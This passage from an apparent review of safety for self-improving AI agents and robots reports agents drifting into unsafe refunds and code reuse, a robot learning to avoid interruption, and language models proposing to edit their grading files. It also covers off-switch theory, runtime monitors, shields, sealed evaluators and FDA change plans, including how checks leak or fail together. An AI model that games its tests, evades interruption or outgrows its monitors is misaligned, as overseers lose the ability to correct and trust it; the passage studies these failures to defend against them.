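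In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's behaviour on test requests was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. Because the memory failed abruptly while the weights decayed gradually, a monthly test might catch the decay in time but miss the memory failure for weeks.

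The tools experiment tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a small program, and in the second, where security mattered, it could reuse that program. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to strip names and telephone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The researchers also made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of them. When told to assess safety first, that model refused 69.0%.

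Simple instructions helped elsewhere too, though never enough. Telling agents to treat memories as references and make their own decision cut unsafe behaviour in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the memory test with 11 frontier models, again found a sharp rise in unsafe behaviour, and called the benefit of such instructions "highly limited". In its tool tests, the rate of successful attacks was zero before the agents could evolve. Afterwards it ranged from 24% to 56% for reused tools and from 82% to 95% for malicious outside code. (The zero is perhaps less impressive than it sounds, since an agent that takes in no outside code can't take in malicious code.)

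### How far this carries over to robots

None of these agents had a body, so the percentages don't transfer to robots. Most of the tests also measured whether an agent refuses a harmful request, which is not the main worry with a robot that serves drinks. Shao and colleagues call for larger studies in realistic, interactive settings.

Some robots store what they learn in a similar way to these agents. The robot in *Dejavu* retrieves relevant past attempts, much as the memory agents did, and ASPIRE's skill library resembles the loop in the tools experiment. ASPIRE's soup task even hints at the same problem, because success collapsed for a while as the library grew. But that was a loss of competence, and nobody was testing for harm.

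Robots might fare better than software agents in some respects. They gather experience slowly, which leaves more time to inspect each update, and a dropped cup is clearer feedback than a customer's star rating after a refund. They might also fare worse, because a robot can cause injuries that cannot be undone, such as a broken hip, while a software agent's mistaken refund can be recovered. Whether robots would fare better or worse overall is an open question. Nguyen and colleagues propose measuring how often updates make a robot less safe, which would help answer it.

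### The X-15 accident of 1967

A machine that adjusted its own control settings played a part in a fatal accident. On 15 November 1967, an X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space, broke up over the United States and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the first and only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

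The X-15's adaptive flight control system adjusted its gain, which is how far a control surface moves for each degree per second of rotation. The gain must be high in thin air, where moving the tail has little effect, but the same gain in dense air would make the aircraft shake. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the system found the right value without measuring the air. The system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size.

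A hand-written rule adjusted the gains for pitch, roll and yaw to suit current conditions. It did not learn from earlier flights, so this was not field learning in the sense used here. The system worked well for most of its 65 flights. For flights out of the atmosphere, NASA rated the aircraft superior to the two X-15s with conventional controls, partly because the high gain damped unwanted motion early in re-entry.

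The X-15's control system could fail much like a machine with a wrong model of its own body. It gauged how strongly the aircraft was responding only from a small oscillation. Large control signals could saturate the electronics and mask that oscillation. In NASA's account, the gain changer was then "misled" and kept raising the gain past the point of instability. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so saturation in one could take away control of the other.

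Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Starting one minute after launch, electrical arcing from the motor of an experimental wingtip probe disturbed the aircraft's systems for nearly three minutes. Adams reported that warning lights had come on. Ground controllers acknowledged his report and kept telling him he looked good. At 10:34:01 he radioed that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30 into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

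The controller therefore contributed late in the accident, but decisively. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from those oscillations destroyed the aircraft, and they list the system's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. But they say the arcing started the accident, and they fault management for not requiring environmental tests of the probe. A key cockpit instrument had two modes that were easy to confuse, and Adams had no backup source of reliable information. They judge that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise describes electrical, control and instrument failures that together shaped the pilot's decisions.

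Even so, the adaptive part of the controller was at fault. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances behind the anomalous behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the original controller. Engineers took the fault as a reason to improve adaptive control rather than abandon it. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive control system planned for the Space Launch System, a much later NASA rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15.

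Adams could also have disengaged the adaptive system. Procedure required him to do so when he switched to manual control, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that this would probably have prevented the oscillations. The evidence suggests that he forgot while under an extremely high workload.

### Can learning weaken acceptance of correction?

The X-15's controller would not have resisted being switched off. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets authorised people correct it. Learning could cause a machine to lose this property.

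A robot could learn to avoid being interrupted without having anything we would call a motive. Suppose a care-home robot's training counts each run that a nurse interrupts as a failure. Any behaviour that happens to precede fewer interruptions, such as working in corridors with no staff, then earns a better score, and the robot does more of it. No part of the robot needs to represent the stop button. If the robot recognises a spoken "stop" through a learned network, that skill can also fade from disuse, like any other learned skill.

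A more theoretical argument concerns machines that weigh up whether to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action but is uncertain of the action's value $U$ to a human. The robot can act at once, which yields $U$, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

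Suppose the human knows $U$ and chooses rationally. She allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it otherwise, so waiting yields $\max(U, 0)$, whose expected value is $E[\max(U,0)]$. Without her, the robot can do no better than the larger of $E[U]$ and 0. Deferring to her is therefore worth

$$\Delta = E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U], 0)$$

The robot's gain from letting the human decide is never negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is always at least as large as both $U$ and 0, so its average is at least as large as either alternative. The gain is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result. The human's decision is useful information, so a robot that works for her benefit has a reason to keep the switch working.

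Suppose a robot estimates that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of $8 - 4 = 4$. Waiting for a human's approval is worth 8, because the human blocks the bad case, so the gain from waiting is $\Delta = 4$. If the robot then learns enough to put the probabilities at 0.99 and 0.01, acting is worth 9.7, waiting is worth 9.9, and $\Delta$ falls to 0.2. If the delay or the use of a nurse's time reduces the value of asking by 0.5, the robot should ask in the first case and go ahead in the second.

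If the robot's new confidence is justified, it should behave this way, since people don't want it to ask permission for every cup. But the confidence may come from faulty learning. A robot whose own choices have filtered its data may estimate the risk at 1% when it is really 20%, and so value a check at 0.2 when the check is worth 4. The kinds of bad learning described above could therefore make a machine less inclined to accept correction just when it most needs it.

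The result also depends heavily on the human's reliability. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the stakes. In the 80/20 case, waiting is worth $8 - 12\varepsilon$, so even with no penalty for asking, the robot does better to wait only if she errs less than a third of the time. In the 99/1 case, the limit is about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a somewhat more favorable model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, but they find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not offer the child an off switch.

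Some assumptions of the off-switch game are hard to meet in a care home. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit the assumption that the human knows the value of the robot's action and the robot doesn't. But the night nurse may have no idea why the robot wants to skip the noon round. The robot must also start with sensible beliefs. If it gives no probability to a bad outcome, it gains nothing by asking a rational human and loses by asking a fallible one. The game also has a single round, in which the robot can't influence the human's judgement by choosing what to show her.

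*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions by having the robot estimate the human's preferences from what she communicates. It proves that, when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave its off-switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those preferences. This is a weaker result than proving that uncertainty is enough. The paper also acknowledges that its assumption of shared prior beliefs is unlikely to hold in practice.

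A more basic objection is that most machines in the field don't calculate expected utilities. A network that turns camera images into movements has no term for $U$ and no model of the person at the switch, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. The practical worry for such machines is the cruder kind of learning, in which interruptions lower a score.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments on software agents bear on this only indirectly. They show that ordinary self-improvement can weaken restraint that developers trained into a model, and that the simplest remedies restore only part of it. Developers may also train in a willingness to be stopped, which could plausibly weaken in the same way. But the misevolution experiments tested harmful requests, misleading memories and unsafe code, not whether an agent that had learned in the field would still obey an order to stop.

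## Can fixed limits contain a machine that learns?

If further training can weaken a restraint that came from training, a safeguard is better kept where training cannot change it. Engineers therefore often split a machine into a part that learns and a separate part, fixed after release, that decides which of the learning part's proposals take effect. This protects much better against hazards that someone foresaw and the fixed part can measure than against hazards nobody specified. It can also fail when the machine's body no longer matches the figures used to set its limits.

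### The Simplex design

The classic version of this split, called Simplex, has three parts. A learned controller does the job well but comes with no guarantee. A runtime monitor checks each proposed action against the safety envelope and can block it. A fallback controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, takes over when the monitor blocks an action.

In each control cycle, the sensors measure the machine's state, the learned controller proposes a command, and the monitor computes whether the fallback could still bring the machine to safety. If it could, the command goes through; otherwise, the fallback takes control and keeps it until the machine is well inside the envelope again. The monitor has to act while the fallback can still prevent harm, so its boundary is set some distance before the point where harm would occur.

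Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, computed such a boundary for a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright on a rotating arm. They described the system by two angles and two speeds, collected in a list $x$, and calculated an index

$$x^{T}Px$$

where $P$ is a fixed table of numbers that an optimisation procedure chose beforehand. While the index is below 1, the fallback can bring the rod back upright. When the index reaches 1, the monitor hands over to the fallback, and it returns control to the neural network only once the index has dropped below 0.1. Without that gap, the two controllers could keep swapping control.

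The boundary was an estimate, so Nesti and colleagues checked it by sampling states along it in simulation and varying the numbers in their model by 5%. They found no state from which the fallback failed, but they acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. The 5% range may also be too narrow for a machine that will be out of reach for years, because a worn motor could well differ from the original by more than that.

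Their second test used a small rover and replaced the equations with zones around obstacles. The rover could drive at up to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the next, and had to stop in the innermost. They set these limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the corridor floor. The rover stopped in time when driven at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After such a stop, a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again, which assumes a person is there.

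The learned part must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. Nesti and colleagues ran both on a rover, in separate virtual machines on one chip. The learned part had an internet connection, but only the monitor's virtual machine, which had none, could command the motors. To imitate an attacker, they doubled the learned part's speed commands. The rover still completed the course, and the monitor slowed it whenever it got too close to the walls.

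*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback need not do the same job as the learned controller. The fallback can therefore be simple. The care-home robot's fallback might only stop the wheels and lower the arm. The resident would then be safe from a collision but would still have no water.

Even a simple fallback has to take over at the right time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that safe switching depends on how well engineers have characterised the states from which the fallback can recover. The robot keeps stopping unnecessarily if they make this region too small, and the fallback takes over too late if they make it too large.

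### Shields

A shield does much of this analysis before the machine starts to learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a version in which engineers write down what must never happen, together with a simplified model of the surroundings. An algorithm treats the two as a game in which the surroundings may make the worst possible move at every turn. It finds the states from which harm is unavoidable, and the shield blocks any action that could lead to one.

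Suppose a robot is crossing a floor divided into squares that ends at a staircase. At each step it may change its speed by one square per step, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed. On the last square before the stairs, a robot moving at speed 2 cannot avoid falling, because it can only slow to 1, which still takes it over the edge. The shield therefore has to step in earlier. On the third square from the stairs, at speed 1, it allows the robot to slow down or hold its speed but blocks it from speeding up.

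The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice after the learner makes it. In both designs, it forbids only actions that could endanger safety, and it works during trial-and-error learning as well as later operation. Shields are attractive for learning in the field because their guarantee doesn't depend on how well the learning goes and depends little on the learning algorithm.

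The shield depends on its model, which has to allow for everything that can happen in the robot's real surroundings. If a freshly waxed floor makes the robot slide one extra square, some states that the shield treats as safe will now lead to a violation whatever the robot does.

Building a shield has become easier, at least in simulation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents tools that generate the model automatically from a simulated grid world and compute the shield once, before training. This works because a program already defines everything that can happen in the grid. Nobody has such a program for a care home, so someone would have to write the model and decide what to leave out.

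### Control barrier functions

Squares and steps suit a grid, but real robots move continuously. A control barrier function handles this with a single number, $h(x)$, that measures the safety margin in state $x$. It is positive inside the safety envelope, zero at the edge and negative outside. The defining condition is that, in every state inside the envelope, some available action $u$ satisfies

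$$\frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h(x), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The margin may shrink no faster than in proportion to what is left of it. If the machine's actions always meet this condition, then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so the margin can approach zero but never cross it. (The general theory allows other functions in place of the constant $\alpha$.) In use, a filter checks each command from the learned controller and replaces any that breaks the condition with the nearest command that satisfies it.

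Suppose a robot must stay half a metre from a wall and is driving straight at it from a distance $d$. The margin is $h = d - 0.5$ and shrinks at the robot's speed $v$, so the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha(d - 0.5)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may move at up to 2 m/s when it is 2.5 metres from the wall, 1 m/s at 1.5 metres and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 metres. The learned controller can take any action that keeps the robot within those limits.

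To keep to this limit from 2 m/s, the robot must slow down at 2 m/s². A robot with weaker brakes could not do this, and its engineers would need a different $h$ or a smaller $\alpha$. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a review of robots that improve themselves, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat the guarantee as conditional on the model of the machine being valid and the required control being feasible.

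Some researchers build the safety condition into training instead of running a filter afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues describe CBF-RL, a method that trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to climb stairs and avoid obstacles without a separate filter at run time. This is reasonable for a robot that stops learning once it is deployed. If the robot keeps learning, later updates change the same weights that encode its caution, so the caution could fade like any other skill that the new data don't exercise. Zhou and colleagues note that removing the filter after training also removes its direct enforcement.

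### When the brakes wear out

A monitor that guards against collisions must allow for the distance the robot covers before its brakes act, plus the distance it needs to stop. With speed $v$, delay $t_d$ and braking $b$, the monitor has to act at a distance of

$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², the robot travels $0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4$ metres before it stops. A monitor that triggers 1.4 metres from an obstacle stops the robot just short of it.

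Suppose that after some years the worn brakes give only 1 m/s². The robot needs $0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4$ metres to stop, but the monitor still triggers at 1.4 metres, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s. Nobody has tampered with anything, and the robot has learned nothing wrong. The monitor enforced its limit exactly, but the limit was out of date. Drift therefore weakens the case for freezing a safety component, just as it weakens the case for freezing the rest of the machine.

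New brakes are the obvious repair. Until they arrive, someone could increase the trigger distance from 1.4 to 2.4 metres, or leave it unchanged and cap the speed at about 1.48 m/s. Both are narrowing changes, meaning they give the machine less authority or a smaller range of action.

The robot could also make the change itself by measuring how quickly it slows down at each stop. Nguyen and colleagues favour something like this, arguing that a robot should learn and update its safe set because its body and surroundings both change. But the limit then depends on the robot's estimate of its own body, which can be wrong in the ways already described.

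A compromise is to let the robot's measurements tighten the limit but never loosen it. A measurement error could then make the robot slower than necessary, but not faster than its engineers approved. When a technician fits new brakes, however, returning to the original limit means loosening the current one, which someone has to authorise. If nobody can, the robot stays slow permanently.

Learning can also make an outdated limit more dangerous. A robot that learns to finish its rounds sooner may drive closer to whatever limit the monitor enforces, and so rely on the monitor more often. Zhou and colleagues recommend that logs record proposed and executed actions separately, because frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy. With such a log, a technician could see that the monitor now corrects the robot 50 times a day, up from twice.

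### Five checks on an update

The designs above mostly check individual actions. Nguyen and colleagues add limits on updates, in five layers ordered roughly from the least demanding check to the most demanding.

One approach starts by limiting how much a single update can change the robot's behavior, so that a harmful change is small enough to notice and reverse. The limit can be tighter when the robot is more uncertain. After a technician replaces a gripper, for instance, the robot would make only small corrections to its grasp until it had some experience with the new one.

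But small updates add up. In the earlier example of a robot whose grip weakened as it handled paper cups, no single update changed the grip by more than 1.5 newtons. A cap of 2 newtons per update would have allowed all of them, including the fourth, which left the grip too weak to steady a walking frame.

The second layer tests each candidate update in a simulator or a world model (a network that predicts the results of actions) before the update reaches the real robot. This test becomes less useful as the robot wears, because the simulated robot stays the same. For example, a simulator that models the brakes as new would pass a driving style that leaves the real robot unable to stop in time.

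The next limit is a ban on losing protected skills. An update fails if it makes the robot worse on any of a set of safety-critical measures, however much it improves everything else. This ban would have caught the fourth grip update if someone had included the walking frame in those measures. Nguyen and colleagues found no existing system that explicitly enforces such a ban.

Zhou and colleagues describe two systems that come close, RPG and HarnessPAI. Both retest an updated robot on tasks it previously managed and accept the change only if it still succeeds. But because they test only past successes, they can omit the skills that matter most in an emergency. For example, a robot that has never had to catch a falling resident would not be tested on that skill.

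The fourth layer compares the robot's changing goals with what its operator wants. Nguyen and colleagues consider this especially important when a robot writes its own rewards, which no person may have examined. This is the layer that would have had to detect the problem when the robot raised its acceptance score by offering less water. It is also the hardest of the five to turn into a test, because the home's staff may never have stated what they wanted from the noon round.

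Finally, people keep the power to pause learning, roll back to a version known to work, and put some components off limits to learning. Only this layer is still available after the robot has adopted an update. However, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that rolling back software does not repair a damaged object.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest automating part of this human role with a system modeled on ShieldAgent, a program that turns written policies into checkable rules for software agents. ShieldAgent had a recall of 90.1%, so it missed about one violation in ten. Nobody has yet built an equivalent for updates to a humanoid.

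Even good checks leave some risk, and over a long service life it accumulates. If the chance of a physical safety violation in round $k$ of learning is at most $\delta_k$, Zhou and colleagues bound the chance of at least one violation in $K$ rounds by

$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_K$$

If a robot updates weekly for five years and the risk from each update is bounded at 1 in 1,000, the bounds add up to 26%. Keeping the sum to 1% would require a bound of about 1 in 26,000 per update, which testing alone could hardly establish. The true risk may be well below the sum, but the sum is a valid bound only if each $\delta_k$ still holds for the robot's condition at the time of that update, including any worn parts.

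### Keeping the checks out of the learner's reach

A system that can edit its own tests can pass them without getting better. In *Governed Individuation*, a technical report that tests part of their proposal for governing robots, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) asked two small language models to repair faulty programs and kept telling them that the programs still failed their checks. In all 12 runs of its hardest task of this kind, each model proposed editing the file that graded it. Across all the tasks, the two models' rates were 27% and 31%.

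The models' attempts to cheat by editing the grading files never produced a pass. How often they tried varied widely between tasks, and on some they rarely or never did, which makes the behaviour hard to predict. When the researchers added a gate that blocked writes to grading files, none of the edits took effect. The gate didn't make the models more capable, and on the hardest tasks neither model found the real repair with or without it.

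Zhou and colleagues describe a more general arrangement for robots, with two separate checks. A verifier inside the learning procedure selects which changes to keep in each round, and may itself change over time. An evaluator outside the procedure consists of tasks and a scoring rule that the procedure cannot read, train on or modify.

The outside evaluator is needed mainly when the verifier changes. A verifier that judged its own revisions could become more lenient and count the extra approvals as progress. The evaluator instead compares the robots that result from using the old and new verifiers. Zhou and colleagues add that, before this test begins, engineers should set the safety criteria for accepting a new verifier.

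Locking the test away does not fully protect it, because its scores can still leak information. Suppose a useless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A procedure that submits 20 such updates has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the procedure also uses the scores to choose its next proposals, it gradually fits itself to the test. Zhou and colleagues therefore require fresh evidence or a statistical correction for reusing the test.

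Records can undermine fixed limits in two less obvious ways. If nobody logs when a person or a fallback stepped in, assisted successes look like proof that the learned controller is safe on its own. A learning procedure that reads logs or outside text may also find instructions there, which it must not treat as permission to change a protected rule.

Someone has to write new tests. If the company that made the robot has closed, the evaluator may stay sealed, but its tasks will still describe the home, the residents and the robot's body as they were when the tests were last updated.

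### A signed boundary

Qin and colleagues combine several of these ideas in what they call a "governable individual". Such a machine may learn anything inside a fixed boundary, and only a signature can widen that boundary.

The boundary is a machine-readable contract. It lists what the machine is for, what it must never do, how much authority it has, which capabilities and bodies it may use, and who may update it. A hash of this contract serves as the machine's identity, and the machine recomputes the hash every time it starts. The contract contains no weights or memories, so the machine can learn for years without changing the hash. Anyone can check that the contract is still the one the machine's operator approved.

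A gate checks every action against the contract based on what the action does, whatever it is called. A routine called "tidy up" that opens the medicine cupboard counts as opening the medicine cupboard. A new skill has to declare the effects it needs, and if all of them fall inside the boundary, the robot may adopt the skill without asking anyone.

The gate must also check what permitted actions can do in combination. The care-home robot might be allowed to read a resident's medical notes and to send messages. Together, these permissions could let it send her notes out of the building, so the gate must treat that flow of information as a separate effect, which the contract may forbid.

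The rules for changing the contract are deliberately lopsided. The machine may narrow its own boundary without a signature. Any change that adds a power needs one, even if it removes other powers at the same time. Moving the learned software to a new body counts as such a change, and so does replacing the underlying model with another supplier's. (Who should hold the signing key is a question in itself.)

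The mathematical result concerns how likely the machine is to exceed its authority. Over $n$ actions,

$$P(\text{any action exceeds the boundary}) \;\le\; \delta_{\text{checker}}(n) + \delta_{\text{bypass}} + \delta_{\text{forgery}}$$

The terms are the chance that the checker wrongly clears an action, the chance that something bypasses the gate, and the chance that someone substitutes a forged contract. None of them depends on how wrong the machine's learned judgement is, as long as the learned part cannot write to the contract, the stored signatures or the gate. A robot that has learned a bad rule may become overcautious or useless, but it cannot give itself new powers. The difficult part is now the checker, which doesn't learn and so doesn't get harder to verify as the robot becomes more capable.

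In the software test of 32 cases, the rate of wrongly allowed actions fell from 75% with name-based checks to zero with a tracer of actual effects. Even in a random sample, zero out of 32 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, and the researchers constructed these cases by hand. The test covered only the software's decisions and did not move any motors. Qin and colleagues caution readers that they have a stake in the system. They also say that the guarantee depends on a sound checker, and that they know of no demonstration that follows one machine through its whole service life under the scheme.

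Qin and colleagues also tried two less demanding alternatives. One was to teach the machine the limits. They gave small language models a principle drawn from earlier refusals, and the models then proposed fewer forbidden actions in new situations. But a control in which the researchers scrambled the reasons for the refusals did as well or better, which suggests that the models had learned general caution rather than the operator's actual rule.

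The other alternative was to test the machine's behaviour from outside and raise an alarm if it changed. Two models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave identical answers to all 24 questions in the test, so the test would have missed a swap between them. A longer test might tell them apart, but it would still check only the behaviour its questions covered. The experiments are small, but they support keeping the boundary outside the learned part. They don't show whether anyone can build a good enough checker for a robot.

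### What fixed limits miss

A robot that stops offering water would pass nearly every check described here, because it still keeps its distance from the walls, opens no forbidden cupboard and gives itself no new powers. These limits mainly prevent harmful acts, and failing to offer water is a harmful omission. An engineer could write a rule such as "never let four waking hours pass without an offer of water", and a monitor could enforce it, but someone has to think of the rule first. A fallback that can only brake also won't bring the water. If a patient depends on an implant, stopping it may be dangerous, so its fallback has to keep doing a basic version of the job.

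There is also no sound checker for open-ended actions because, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, no general method can decide what effects an arbitrary program will have. They instead restrict the machine to a limited set of well-defined actions whose effects software can trace, which gives up some of the flexibility that made learning attractive. With a robot, the software can measure that the arm pushed with 15 newtons, but whether the push steadied the resident or knocked her over depends on how she was standing.

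A good limit can become a bad one, as with the brakes, but engineers can also set a fixed limit wrongly from the first day. Qin and colleagues note that a contract that is too tight prevents the machine from doing work it could do, while one that is too loose makes the signature pointless because the machine never needs to ask for it. If the machine asks too often, people start signing without reading. People can at least read the contract and argue about it, which is an advantage over a limit in the model's weights.

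The last problem arises when the part that proposes an action and the part that checks it make the same mistake. Suppose that 1 proposal in 100 is dangerous and the checker misses 1 dangerous proposal in 100. If the errors are independent, 1 proposal in 10,000 is both dangerous and approved. But if half of the dangerous proposals come from a misreading that the checker shares, the figure rises to about 1 in 200. Zhou and colleagues warn of this problem in systems where one learned model both proposes actions and assesses their safety. Learning can also make the error worse. Luo and colleagues point out that an automatic check on whether a grasp succeeded can miss what it does not sense, and that learning can then reinforce the faulty grasp.

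*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to give the two parts different algorithms or sensors so that they are less likely to fail together. Running them as separate software is not enough. In the rover that Nesti and colleagues built, the monitor and the neural network ran in isolation but used the same lidar distances, so a bad reading would have given both the wrong distance. A contact bumper would detect a glass door that the lidar's laser had passed through, but only when the rover touched it.

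## Can a regulator approve changes before they happen?

Manufacturers design most of these limits themselves, but many machines also need a regulator's approval before sale, and that approval usually rests on tests of one version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time, expects it to stay largely unchanged, and generally requires a further submission if the manufacturer later needs to change it.

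This works well enough for a locked algorithm, but badly for what regulators call an adaptive algorithm, which keeps changing after release. The version in use soon differs from the one the regulator examined. Reviewing every change would also delay updates that the manufacturer makes itself. In the simulation from Perth, monthly retraining kept the bed forecasts fairly accurate while the frozen model's errors grew. If each retraining had needed a six-month review, the hospital would have had at most two new versions a year, each trained on data at least six months old.

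The alternative is for the regulator to approve a procedure for making changes before anyone knows exactly how the changed product will behave.

### The FDA's change control plans

In 2019, the FDA proposed approving changes to medical devices in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes future changes and the tests they must pass, and the FDA reviews it together with the product. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Normally a manufacturer needs a new submission for a change that alters a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Section 515C removes this requirement for changes that are consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised.

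The current guidance for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It has the same three-part plan as the FDA's 2024 version, which explains the parts as follows:

- The description of modifications sets out the planned changes and the performance the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results that count as a pass.
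- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The guidance is advisory, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the statute. Under section 515C, the FDA may require a plan to include labelling that keeps users informed as the device changes, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device stops working as intended.

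### An alarm that its maker retrains

Patient monitoring software is one of six example products in the 2024 guidance. The version described here is hypothetical, and its figures are invented. The software monitors the heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level of adults in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. At approval, it detects 95% of episodes of instability and gives six false alarms per patient per day. Nurses may start to ignore the alarm because it is wrong so often, so the manufacturer wants to improve the software with data from the hospitals that use it.

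In the description of modifications, the manufacturer writes that it will retrain the model up to four times a year to reduce false alarms. The patients, the three input signals and the purpose of the alarm will stay the same.

The FDA's guidance divides the modification protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. For the alarm, engineers collect recordings from 20 hospitals for training and reserve recordings from ten others for testing. They retrain the model by a set method. A new version passes if it catches at least 94% of the episodes in the test recordings and gives fewer false alarms than the version in use. The update procedures cover how hospitals receive the new version, what the manufacturer tells the nurses and how a hospital can return to the old version.

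A model that learns to stay silent more often may miss episodes in patients who are rare in the new recordings, such as people with pacemakers. The impact assessment has to address this risk, and the manufacturer could reduce it by also requiring a minimum result for each patient group large enough to measure.

The FDA authorises the software and the plan together. Over the next two years, the manufacturer considers four changes.

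| Change | Episodes caught | False alarms per patient per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First retraining | 95% | 4 | Release under the plan |
| Second retraining | 92% | 2 | Fails the protocol, so hospitals keep the previous version |
| Use with newborn babies | 96% | 4 | New submission |
| Warning an hour before an episode | 90% | 5 | New submission |

Although the version for newborns has the best detection rate in the table, it needs a new submission because the plan covers only adults. The early warning also needs one because it would give the software a new purpose. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a flowchart in the August 2025 guidance that helps manufacturers decide whether a change still needs a submission. Changes too minor to need a submission even without a plan do not belong in the plan, and the manufacturer simply documents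 them.

The fixed minimum of 94% limits how far small losses can add up. If the plan instead let each version catch one percentage point fewer episodes than the last, the alarm could go from catching 95% of episodes to 87% after eight updates, even though every update had passed. Section 515C guards against a related problem between products. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version of the older one that existed before any changes under that plan.

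### Automatic changes and local versions

In the alarm example, engineers retrain the model and decide whether to release it. The FDA guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". A plan for automatic changes has the same three parts, but the software has to carry out at least some of the protocol without an engineer.

Approving changes in advance is hard when the software doesn't receive the right answer. If the alarm stays silent and a nurse adjusts a drip ten minutes later, the software may have missed an episode, or the nurse may have been doing her usual round. Someone usually has to review the records to find out. Confirmation can take weeks, as it did for Kopanitsa's diagnostic system, so an automatic protocol would have to wait or rely on a quicker signal that might be wrong.

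A manufacturer also has to choose between sending one version to every hospital and giving each hospital its own. A local version can adapt to a hospital's patients and equipment, but there is less evidence to test it with. If the alarm truly catches 95% of episodes, then a test on $n$ independent episodes measures this with a margin of error of roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{n}}$$

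The margin of error is about 1 percentage point with 2,000 episodes from many hospitals, but about 4.3 points with 100 episodes from one hospital. That hospital could hardly tell an alarm that catches 95% of episodes from one that catches 91%.

The FDA's advice on test data also suits a version shared across hospitals better than one tuned to a single hospital. The agency recommends test data that generally come from several sites, different from those that supplied the training data, which helps show that a model works in unfamiliar hospitals. A model tuned to one hospital must work on that hospital's future patients, and good results elsewhere are weaker evidence that it will.

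The problem is more severe for a home robot, which may serve one resident who might stumble twice a year. The robot could adapt to her voice under a plan that tests the changes on recordings of her speech, but it could not collect enough stumbles to test a new way of catching her.

### How many devices have a plan?

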